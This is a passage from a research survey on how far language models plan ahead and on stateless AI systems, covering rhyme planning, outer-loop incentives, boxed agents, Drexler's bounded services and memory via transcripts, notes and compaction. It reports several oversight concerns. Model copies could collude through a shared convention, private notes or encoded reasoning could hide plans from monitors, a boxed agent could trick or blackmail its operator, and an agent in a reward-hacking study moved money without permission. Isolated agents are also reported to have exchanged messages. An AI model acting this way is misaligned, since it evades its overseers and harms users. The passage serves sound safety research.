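Rofin and colleagues removed individual features in Gemma 2, a pretrained language model, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mainly affected later predictions were not the most useful for guessing upcoming tokens with a linear probe, and if anything were less useful. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result also means that decoding a future token from a network's state is poor evidence that the network was preparing for it.

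How far ahead a model computes depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on strings from a formal grammar computed information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held a good deal of information about much later tokens.

Developers can also train for anticipation directly, by adding outputs that predict several tokens ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) defines the anticipation cost of such methods as the loss in next-token quality divided by the gain in predicting future tokens. At the scale tested, more anticipation eventually made next-token prediction worse, much as in Oesterheld's model. But the anticipation cost varied widely between methods, and was about a hundred times higher for two existing methods than for the best version of LightMTP.

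### Rhymes chosen in advance

Anthropic's best-known evidence of planning comes from a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", the model ends the second line with "rabbit". Jacopin (2026) summarises the evidence in *Planning or Improvisation?*. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect. In a test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

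Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can choose a rhyme several words early. It doesn't show that this reduces the model's accuracy on the next token. The first words of a line depend on how it will end, so choosing "rabbit" at the line break may help predict the next word.

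Smaller, openly available models give mixed results. At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the expected rhyme and strengthened those for another. In Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme, but they found no strong evidence that the models adapted the words leading up to it. In Gemma2 9B, *What's the plan?* found a rhyme feature active at the line break after a couplet's first line. The feature is inactive after the second line, where no rhyme is due.

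Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using seven combinations of model, feature-finding tool and rhyme. Steering worked only at the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word or one token earlier, and the effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line, the injected word became the line's first word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change.

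These tools pick out features that produce particular words, so they could miss a plan stored in another form. Jacopin therefore also ran a version of the swap test from *Where's the Plan?*, which doesn't need these tools, and replaced the entire state at the line break in every layer. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was swapped.

Jacopin thinks this limits where the Haiku result applies but does not refute it, because the models were far smaller than Haiku. In the controls, randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at the last token of the prompt, so finding a single position where steering works is weak evidence of planning by itself. The Haiku experiment is more convincing because steering worked at a position well before the rhyme.

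### An outer loop that undoes a discount of zero

Pre-caching and rhyme planning both happen within one text. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how a learner can come to look beyond its episode, focusing on systems that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

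One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at any given step. But an agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With the discount $\gamma$ set to zero, the learner should consider only the present step and defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected.

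The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once. After every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly adjusts the copies' learning rates. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each was still trained with $\gamma=0$.

The rewards in the table may explain this. The outer loop scores learners by their reward at the last step of the interval. A learner that cooperates at that step has probably cooperated at the step before too, so it tends to get 0, while a habitual defector gets −1/2. The loop therefore copies cooperators. This copying is also a weight update, and it depends on effects that the discount was supposed to exclude.

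Krueger and colleagues identified two mechanisms and tested each separately. One is an outer loop, which can reward results over a longer period. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only if $T$ was greater than one.

The other mechanism is correlation between successive actions, which can produce cooperation without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. In the extreme case where every action repeats the last, the estimates are −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, even though defecting would earn more at any given step. With $\gamma=0$, Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent could also cooperate by reasoning that its copies at other steps will act as it does, but here the cooperation results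 from simple averaging.

A second test shows the same problem in prediction. The learner predicts two random numbers whose average is zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent learned to predict zero, while those trained with population-based training often gave the worse prediction that made later predictions easier.

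The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy has moved to another before the benefit arrives, so a different learner receives it. This returned behaviour in both tests to nearly normal, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and $T=1$.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed its readership faster. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, so a test on a weak system could miss the problem.

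The simulation is simple, and its designers built in the influence on readers. But an outer loop doesn't have to be automatic. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever version of a chatbot brings the most users back is running a similar loop by hand, whatever discount factor its training code uses.

### When the model reads its own output

Reinforcement learning on whole answers ends consequence-blindness without any outer loop. Suppose people continue a certain prompt with token A 30% of the time and token B 70%. Pretraining moves the model's probability for A towards 0.3 and no further, because the model's prediction can't change the rest of the training text.

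In reinforcement learning, the model continues from whichever token it sampled. Suppose that answers beginning with A earn an average reward of 0.9 and those beginning with B earn 0.4. At the pretrained probabilities, the average reward is $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.4=0.55$. The expected gradient on the score that the network gives to A, before it converts scores into probabilities, is

$$p_A\,(R_A-\bar R)=0.3\times(0.9-0.55)=0.105$$

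This stays positive until A is nearly certain, so updates keep making A more likely. A gets credit for what it leads to, regardless of how often people would write it. Oesterheld had set aside this case, in which one prediction becomes the input to the next.

Training credits a step for later results only within the same answer, unless the developer scores a longer exchange or adds an outer loop. The developer can remove this credit within the answer by treating each step as its own episode, as MONA does.

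### The steering tests of 2022

In 2022, two researchers tried to detect this kind of steering from a model's outputs alone. They gave language models more than 1,000 prompts asking them to choose randomly between options A and B, with equal probability. In the main tests, one option contained false or offensive statements and the other something harmless, such as a greeting. They measured only the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B". The letters themselves are neutral, so avoiding the one assigned to the false or offensive text seemed to require looking ahead to that text.

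Three of four InstructGPT models (versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions) noticeably avoided the letter paired with offensive text, compared with the original GPT-3 models and with control prompts. The researchers later realized that this did not establish non-myopia. Both options were already in the prompt, so a model could avoid a letter merely because it stood next to offensive text. Most of the InstructGPT models had also been fine-tuned by imitating human demonstrations and highly rated samples, not by reinforcement learning, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

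A reader raised a more general objection. Suppose the prompt says that the dialogue comes from an assistant that never says anything offensive. Suppose also that A and B are equally common to begin with, and that 90% of continuations after A turn offensive but none after B do. A model that only predicts text should then give A the probability

$$P(A\mid\text{inoffensive})=\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx0.09$$

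When the prompt says a dialogue is inoffensive, a model avoids openings that inoffensive dialogues rarely have, and it does so without predicting the current token any less accurately. Fine-tuning can teach a model to expect inoffensive text even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The model then avoids the same openings, though no instruction explains why.

Another reader pointed out that the probability of a two-token text is the product of two next-token probabilities:

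$$P(x_1,x_2)=P(x_1)\,P(x_2\mid x_1)$$

A model that assigns the right probability to the first token, and to the rest of the text given that token, also assigns the right probability to the whole text. It therefore can't improve its prediction of the whole text by predicting the first token less accurately. For a model with enough capacity, predicting one token at a time and predicting whole texts have the same best solution.

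The researchers planned a follow-up comparing prompts where a letter was a sufficient answer with prompts where the model would probably go on to repeat the option's text. They would treat stronger avoidance of the letters for offensive options in the second group as evidence of non-myopia. But a model that predicts inoffensive text would show the same difference, because choosing one of those letters makes offensive output more likely only if the option's text follows.

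Krueger and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by designing the rewards themselves, so they knew exactly what a myopic learner would do. The 2022 researchers proposed a way to get a similar baseline for a language model. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and just once it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long run of the letter "a". A model that only predicts should produce the symbol after "this" about once in 10,000 times. If it produces the symbol much more often, it may be steering towards text that is easy to predict. Finding suitable cases would require a thorough search of the training data.

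## Statelessness: what a system without memory cannot do

A developer who can't be sure how far ahead a model looks can still try to take away its memory. A system that keeps nothing between uses can't by itself carry over a plan that needs several uses to complete. How much protection this gives depends on what the system forgets.

### The definition and its neighbours

Suppose a system receives inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and produces outputs $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ It is stateless if one fixed rule $\pi$ gives the probability of each output from the present input alone:

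$$P(y_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_t,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})=\pi(y_t\mid x_t)$$

A pocket calculator without a memory key is stateless because 7 × 8 gives 56 regardless of what anyone typed before. A stateless system can also have random output, as when a language model samples its tokens, as long as each use makes fresh random draws.

A stateless system needs frozen weights, but freezing the weights is not enough to make a system stateless. If a developer retrains a model every night on the day's conversations, Monday's inputs affect Tuesday's outputs, even though each call looks stateless on its own. A recurrent network can retain information from an hour ago without changing its weights, because it updates an internal vector as it reads.

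An episodic reset erases the system's memory at set points, such as the end of a game. Between resets the system can remember everything, so it is stateless only if the whole episode counts as a single use.

Isolation, which means that copies of a system can't send each other messages, is different from statelessness. Ten stateless copies of a translation model could pass a draft from one to the next, with each draft forming part of the next copy's present input. Two isolated copies could each keep a record of their own earlier work.

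A chat model is a harder case because whether it is stateless depends on what counts as its input. The software usually sends the model the whole transcript at every turn. If a user asks for the capital of France and then "How many people live there?", the second answer depends on the first question. The model is stateless if its input is the transcript, but not if its input is only the latest message. The transcript matters for safety because it includes the model's own earlier words, which the model can use as notes. It can use files and other parts of its environment in the same way.

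The KV cache matters here only if the software could not rebuild it from the transcript. If the software drops old text but keeps the cache entries computed from it, the output can depend on text that is no longer in the input, as it did in DeLise and Cromelin's experiments.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that developers provide advanced AI as a broad range of services, with no need for a single self-improving agent. Each service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His main example is translation. A translator might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but its task ends once it has translated the text.

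The proposal separates learning from competence. Drexler points out that an expert whose brain could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. Software developers routinely make this separation. They pool experience from many deployed copies, train a new version on it, and release that version as a fixed object that they can test beforehand. They can also restart a system from a saved checkpoint to control what it retains. In the arrangement closest to statelessness, they apply the same fixed instance to many problems, so that every answer is a single move made without knowledge of earlier ones.

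A common objection to having several superintelligent systems check one another's answers is that they would collude to deceive their users. Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. It becomes fragile when many actors have different knowledge and opposing objectives, and each makes one decision and sees few of the others' actions. Using instances without memory also makes collusion harder, because a system can't reciprocate help it has no record of.

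Another claim is that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. This is true whatever the component's weights are, but it helps only if developers control what information reaches each system, in training as well as in use. Drexler assumes that developers can control this.

The argument about collusion also holds only if the systems differ from one another. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they could all follow the same convention, such as approving any answer that contains a certain phrase, without remembering anything or exchanging messages. Wiping their memory would not remove the convention, but using critics that were built and trained differently might.

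Drexler also expects that strong optimisation for bounded tasks that use few resources will remove planning that doesn't serve the task, because such planning uses up resources. He supports this prediction about what training tends to produce with argument and analogy (a competitive racing car has no room for passengers), not with experiments. He does not claim that any particular control is necessary or sufficient, and he expects that people will build the riskier kind of agent anyway unless someone actively prevents it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he later judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

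### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a reinforcement learner that keeps its memory but runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero.

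At step $j$ of episode $i$, when it is not learning from a human mentor, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\;\Big|\;h_{<(i,j)}\Big]$$

where $m$ is the number of steps in an episode. The sum covers only the current episode, but the history $h_{<(i,j)}$ goes back through all the earlier ones. BoMAI is therefore not stateless. It needs its history to learn, and only the count of rewards starts afresh.

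The safety argument is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then the episode's rewards are fixed, so gaining power outside can't increase them.

Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in this argument. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and the reward ends up as a number in the computer's memory. BoMAI could come to believe that the stored number is what counts, and that it might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief predicts everything seen so far as well as the intended one does. They conclude more generally that good properties in a causal diagram of the setup don't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent plans with its own model of the world, not the designer's diagram.

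The proposed remedy makes such beliefs less likely from the start. Each candidate world-model gets an initial probability proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells it may use to work out what happens during an episode and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that needs six more cells than its rival starts out a million times less likely, other things being equal. Modelling the room alone should take less memory than modelling the room and the outside world together, so the penalty favours models in which the outside world does not change until the door opens.

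A world-model is benign, in the paper's terms, if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode brought about. Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches one. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models that BoMAI considers.
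- Any dangerous model that stays accurate needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room really is sealed.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about memory. As a first check, the researchers looked at a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning agents and found that, among those scoring above the median, memory use rose with environment size. They offer this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested.

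The guarantee covers the long run, and Cohen and colleagues give only informal reasons for confidence before then. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Inside the room, it has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a bad answer later and try again. They worry more about blackmail, but think a threat to cause damage outside the room would rarely be credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving.

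### Why a stateless host can't keep a word

In the game of hangman, a host thinks of a word and a player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, use the game to show something that an agent limited to the public conversation cannot do. Their public-only chat agent is stateless with the transcript as its input. If $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far and $x_t$ the latest message, then

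$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t)$$

The host must meet two requirements. Hidden-state consistency means that every reply is the one the rules require for some fixed secret. Public underdetermination means that the transcript leaves at least one other secret possible until the game itself settles which secret it is. According to the theorem, no public-only chat agent can guarantee both.

Two possible secret words are enough for the proof. Suppose the board shows six blanks and the player asks for an A. The host must put an A in the third place if the secret is "planet", and say that there is none if it is "jungle". The transcript is the same in both cases, so the agent answers "no A" with the same probability $q$ in both. To be reliable, it would need $q=1$ for "jungle" and $q=0$ for "planet". Randomising doesn't help, because at $q=\tfrac12$ the agent is wrong half the time whichever word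 was chosen.

This proves only that the agent must fail for some secret, which is slightly less than the theorem's wording suggests. An agent whose weights always lead it to "planet" would pass, because it could work out the same word at every turn and give replies that fit it, even while the transcript left other words open. An agent that derived its word from the player's opening message by a fixed rule would pass too. A stateless agent can't stick to a choice that could have gone differently with the same weights and the same text.

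An agent that makes a real choice must therefore either keep the secret in a private memory or have a transcript that already determines it, in plain words or in a code that only the agent can read.

The theorem can be read as a safety guarantee that applies whatever the weights are. A stateless agent can't pick one of two servers at random and reliably return to it later without recording its choice. It can still attack the same server every time if training has put that aim into its weights, because this doesn't require memory.

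### The forked-dialogue test

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models, two from the GPT-OSS family and two from Qwen3. A scripted player started a game and took four turns, and then the researchers split the conversation into branches. In one branch, the player asked the agent to reveal its secret word. In the others, the player asked whether the secret was a particular word, testing five candidates that all fitted the game so far, including the word revealed in the first branch. The agent passed if it confirmed that word and rejected the other four. To split a conversation with a stateless agent, the researchers only had to copy the transcript. With the other agents, they also had to copy the memory into each branch.

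In a second task, the agent played a patient with a hidden condition, as it might to help a medical student practise diagnosis, and the player asked about symptoms. The table gives the share of 50 runs that passed for each combination, first with the transcript alone and then with the best of the researchers' private-memory designs.

| Model | Hangman, transcript only | Hangman, private memory | Diagnosis, transcript only | Diagnosis, private memory |
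|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 76% | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 98% | 26% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 92% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 100% | 14% | 56% |

The timing of the split made little difference. The researchers tried it after two, four, six and eight turns in hangman games played by GPT-OSS 120B. The agent with only the transcript passed 8–18% of the time, and the one with a private memory passed 96–98% of the time.

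A model could have passed by arriving at the same word in every branch, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-OSS 120B did reveal "planet" most often, GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple", but these tendencies were evidently not enough. The models also failed in different ways. In hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several candidates, while GPT-OSS 20B tended to reject them all. Qwen3 32B often gave away the patient's condition during the conversation, which may be why a private memory helped it so little on that task.

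Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve pieces of the conversation. In hangman, these scored between 0% and 14%, as expected if the secret was never in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the memory systems do no better than the plain models, but in the diagnosis results one of them, Mem0, raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 50%.

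In November 2025 the researchers also played hangman with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through their ordinary chat interfaces. A summary of Gemini's reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" in the first turn. When asked in the second turn whether the word contained an A, it reasoned from "JUNGLE" and answered no. The interface had discarded the first turn's reasoning, including the chosen word. Discarding the reasoning is a product decision that a company can reverse without changing the model.

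### What the repair gives up

Baldelli and colleagues treat this as a defect and try to repair it. The simplest repair, keeping all of the model's earlier reasoning, raised hangman scores to between 82% and 98%, but the stored text grows quickly. Their own designs instead keep a short note that the user never sees, usually under 100 tokens, or about a tenth as much text. In the better version, the model answers, and a separate call then updates the note from the conversation, the model's reasoning and its reply. The software adds the note to the next prompt. Letting the model decide when to update the note worked less well. With the simplest kind of update, which rewrites the whole note, this approach scored 12% to 78% on hangman, compared with 76% to 100% when the update always followed the answer.

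This repair removes the statelessness that a developer might want for safety. A note that can store "planet" can also store an intention, and the first heading in the researchers' template is for goals and plans. The model's answers are no longer single moves made without knowledge of earlier ones, which is what Drexler relied on to disrupt collusion. A developer who refuses the repair keeps that protection but cannot offer a reliable simulated patient or any other service that depends on a freely chosen secret.

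The private note is hidden from the user, but the developer can still read it, limit its length or delete it. A length limit won't keep out a plan, though, because a plan written in ordinary English fits easily into 100 tokens.

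## State carried through context, notes and the environment

A system can have state even if its developer doesn't give the model a private note. Software feeds a language model's output back to the model as input, so whatever the model writes is available on the next run.

### A counter that remembers nothing

Take a stateless function that finds the last number in a text and outputs that number plus one. Now append each output to the text and run the function again:

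| Run | Text it reads | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 1 2 | 3 |

After a thousand runs the output is 1,000, so the function and its text have together counted the runs. If someone changes the last number to 40, the next output is 41, and if they delete the text, the count is lost. A slightly longer rule could make the function print something different when the last number is 500. That behaviour would depend on 500 earlier runs, even though the function itself stores nothing between runs.

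The count can be stored in text that doesn't look like a number. Another fixed function could count the letters in the last word and output a word one letter longer. After seven runs, the text might be "I do not know where Oliver studied". A person would read this as a remark about Oliver, but the function could still get the count from the seven letters in "studied".

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe text generation in the same way. If $\mathcal{M}$ is one run of the model, including the random draw of a token, and $S_k$ is the text after $k$ runs, then

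$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus\mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means appending. As long as the software keeps the whole text, the KV cache contains only what the network could recompute from it, so nothing except the tokens lasts from one run to the next.

Their analogy is a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add only one word before each reset. They would write down results without the working, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else understands.

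Levy and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is stored state and need not be an explanation. Their example is the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each calculated from all the earlier ones. A program that appends each number to a list needs the 14 to calculate the 42, but the list doesn't explain how the program did the calculation. The program could also write down only some of the numbers and recompute the rest, or add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back.

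The argument shows that reasoning text can be useful without being faithful, but it doesn't establish that real models use a private code. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may lead models to store state in the usual meaning of words.

Experiments can test whether a model uses what it has written. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to multiply step by step and then changed single values in its working. In 8493 × 7, the first step gives 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model answered 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result the changed carry implies. Removing the words from the working and leaving only numbers and symbols hardly affected accuracy.

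The model did not use every stored value, though. When one of the digits was 1, it tended to copy the other number and ignore an altered carry. When it did so, the carry was readable in the working but had no effect on the result.

### How much the loop can compute

A deterministic language model that reads texts of limited length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that it could read and write, without changing the model's weights. It showed that the combination can simulate a universal Turing machine, which means it can run any algorithm.

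*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) replaces the external memory with the model's own output, treating the text as a queue. The model reads the two symbols at the front and adds one or two at the back, and then the software moves the reading window forward by one symbol. A set of 1,857 rules for what to add is enough to run any algorithm, and the researchers found a prompt that makes a Llama 4 model follow all of them.

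The construction works even for networks with random, untrained weights, although the researchers had to train an encoder and a decoder to translate between the rules' symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. The proof also requires a text that can grow without limit. It shows what someone could get a model to compute with the right setup, but not what models do unprompted. Still, it shows that a system isn't necessarily computationally simple just because the model inside it is stateless.

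### Policies that learn to use external memory

Reinforcement learning researchers studied this arrangement long before language models. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave a memoryless agent external memory bits. The agent chooses each action from its current observation alone, but that observation includes the bits, and its actions include setting and clearing them.

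Their main example is a cart that has to drive to a loading point and bring its load back. The cart can't observe whether it is loaded, so a position in the middle of the track looks the same in both directions. A memoryless policy therefore can't always choose the correct direction there. One bit of memory is enough to solve the problem. The cart sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left while it is clear.

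The agent learned from rewards alone, with no preset meaning for the bit. On a track with five locations, most runs converged to the optimal solution of nine steps.

Peshkin and colleagues compared two learning algorithms, and they performed about equally well until the researchers added a second loading point where picking up a load brought a penalty. After a trial that ended there, the SARSA algorithm penalised every choice along the way, including the sensible ones. VAPS, the other algorithm, adjusts each choice in proportion to

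$$N_{x,u}-\mathbb{E}[N_{x,u}]$$

where $N_{x,u}$ is how often the agent took action $u$ after observing $x$, and the second term is how often its policy would have been expected to. An unlikely wrong turn therefore gets most of the blame. VAPS consistently reached a nearly optimal policy, while SARSA did not. Whether an agent learns to use a memory can therefore depend on how training assigns credit.

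*The act of remembering* (2020) states formally that adding an external memory can't make the best memoryless policy worse, because the policy could ignore the memory. It also states that if the memory is expressive enough, the best memoryless policy using it does as well as the best policy of any kind. In that case, guaranteeing that the policy is memoryless doesn't limit how well the whole system can use its past.

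### Traces left in the world

An agent may not even need a component that was designed as memory. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different observation. Their example is a folded page corner. A reader who sees one can be certain that the page was once unfolded. In symbols, $o$ is an artifact of $o'$ if

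$$\mathbb{P}(O_{t'}=o'\mid O_t=o)=1$$

for some earlier time $t'$. Their theorem says that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation and still carry the same information about what comes next.

In one set of experiments, an agent searched a 13 × 13 grid for a goal. Without a visible path, simple linear agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach it. With the shortest path drawn on the grid, an agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 and no path. Some agents also benefited from random paths and landmarks, so they weren't just following a line to the goal.

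A path drawn by the researchers is more like a signpost than the agent's own memory, so the more relevant test is the one in which the agent left a trail that gradually faded. Agents with a trail generally earned more reward, but the difference met the researchers' standard for externalised memory at only one of the network sizes they tested, 256 weights. The environment also drew the trail automatically, so the agent did not choose to leave it. Still, the agent learned to use the trail without being directly rewarded for it.

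Language models can act on traces of this kind with their weights frozen. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise its earlier social media posts to get more engagement. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. In another example, an agent that had to pay a bill got an insufficient-funds error and moved money from elsewhere without permission. These feedback loops only require the result of one attempt to appear in the text for the next, whereas Krueger and colleagues' population-based training needed weight updates to reward effects on later inputs.

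Testing single prompts would miss this problem because it develops over several rounds. It would also miss communication between copies of a system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages during an evaluation in July.

### Learning within the context

A model with frozen weights can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. The examples change the keys and values that later positions read, which changes the model's answer. The model loses what it learned once the context is gone.

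Attention can do this by carrying out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt gives two examples of a rule $y=wx$, namely $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, and asks for $y$ at $x=3$. Start from $w=0$ with the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)^2$. The gradient is $-(1\times2+2\times4)=-10$, so one step of size 0.2 gives $w=2$ and the prediction 6. The same prediction comes from

$$0.2\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x)=0.2\,(2\times3+4\times6)=6$$

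This is attention without its usual normalisation. The $x_i$ are the keys, the $y_i$ are the values, and the new $x$ is the query. The network's weights don't have to change, because the updated $w$ never appears explicitly.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) gives a construction of this kind and reports that small attention-only networks trained on many regression problems closely matched it. This matters for safety because such a network contains a learning procedure that its developers did not write, although the procedure's only objective in these experiments was to fit numerical data.

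Later researchers kept the idea of a learned optimiser but questioned whether it was gradient descent. Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* that transformers trained on linear regression improved from layer to layer more like Newton's method, which converges much faster than gradient descent.

The evidence is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. The sum above does not depend on the order of the examples. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2024), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared learning from the prompt with actual gradient descent on the same examples in a pretrained LLaMA model, and found that the two differed in their sensitivity to that order. Some networks do learn an optimiser, but nobody has shown that large language models generally learn from a prompt this way.

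Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, tested how well models apply what their context has taught them when nothing reminds them to. The benchmark has 300 items of around 500 tokens each, in three equal groups:

- In the procedural items, a model learns a new rule from one to three examples, goes through 10 to 15 turns of misleading material, and must then apply the rule at the first attempt.
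- In the conditioning items, a cue such as a certain keyword repeatedly comes before a failure. After two unrelated turns the cue returns, and the model should avoid the action that failed.
- The priming items measure whether an evocative passage influences a later creative task, compared with a neutral passage.

The best of the 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65.3%, followed by Qwen3-32B at 64.1% and GPT-5 at 63.0%. The models scored much higher on learning to prefer an action (75.0%) than on learning to hold back from one (17.6%). The texts fit easily in the context, so the models had the information but failed to act on it. Adding a memory system did not reliably help.

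The three highest-scoring models are from 2025, and the human baseline comes from only five doctoral students in computer science, so the scores are best read as a snapshot. The difference between preferring and avoiding is more interesting for safety, because a warning in the transcript was much less likely than an invitation to change what these models did.

### Text memories and compaction

A long task eventually fills the context, and the software then has to shorten or drop older text. *MemAgent* and *MemSearcher* handle this by having the model keep a short text memory and rewrite it as it works.

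*MemAgent* (2025) splits a long document into chunks $c^1,\ldots,c^K$. After each chunk, the model writes a new memory from the chunk and the previous memory:

$$m^k\sim p(\,\cdot\mid c^k,\,m^{k-1})$$

The memory has a fixed maximum length, so the compute per chunk stays constant however long the document is. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write memories that lead to good answers. *MemSearcher* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that search for information. It keeps the context under 4,000 tokens and outperforms agents that keep their full history.

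A bad memory update can lose information permanently. *MemTrain* (2026) describes a case in which the first chunk gave a fact about the director Adriana Trigiani, but only the second chunk showed that she was the person in question. By then, a model that had not been trained on memory tasks had dropped the fact from its memory and could not answer. After that training, the model kept the fact.

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar limit to a model's reasoning. The model reasons in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the software clears the context, including the KV cache, and starts again with the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. Each later chunk therefore adds 4,000 new tokens, and five chunks give $8{,}000+4\times4{,}000=24{,}000$ tokens of reasoning.

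After reinforcement learning in this setup, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did at least as well on mathematics problems as one trained with all 24,000 tokens in view. Training also took less compute. For chains averaging over 90,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that it would take 7 months on a single H100 processor, compared with 27 for the ordinary method.

A model whose context was cleared after each chunk of reasoning learned to write, near the end of each chunk, what it needed to continue, so the resets did not interrupt its plan. The reward for the final answer reinforces every chunk, including the text carried across each reset, whereas MONA stops rewards at step boundaries. Several existing reasoning models, with up to 120 billion parameters, could often continue across a reset without special training.

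The reset does help a monitor, though, because everything the model can use from earlier reasoning has to fit in a known stretch of text that a person or another program can read. That text is easily long enough to hold a plan, but a monitor only has to look for it there.

### Memories stored as activations

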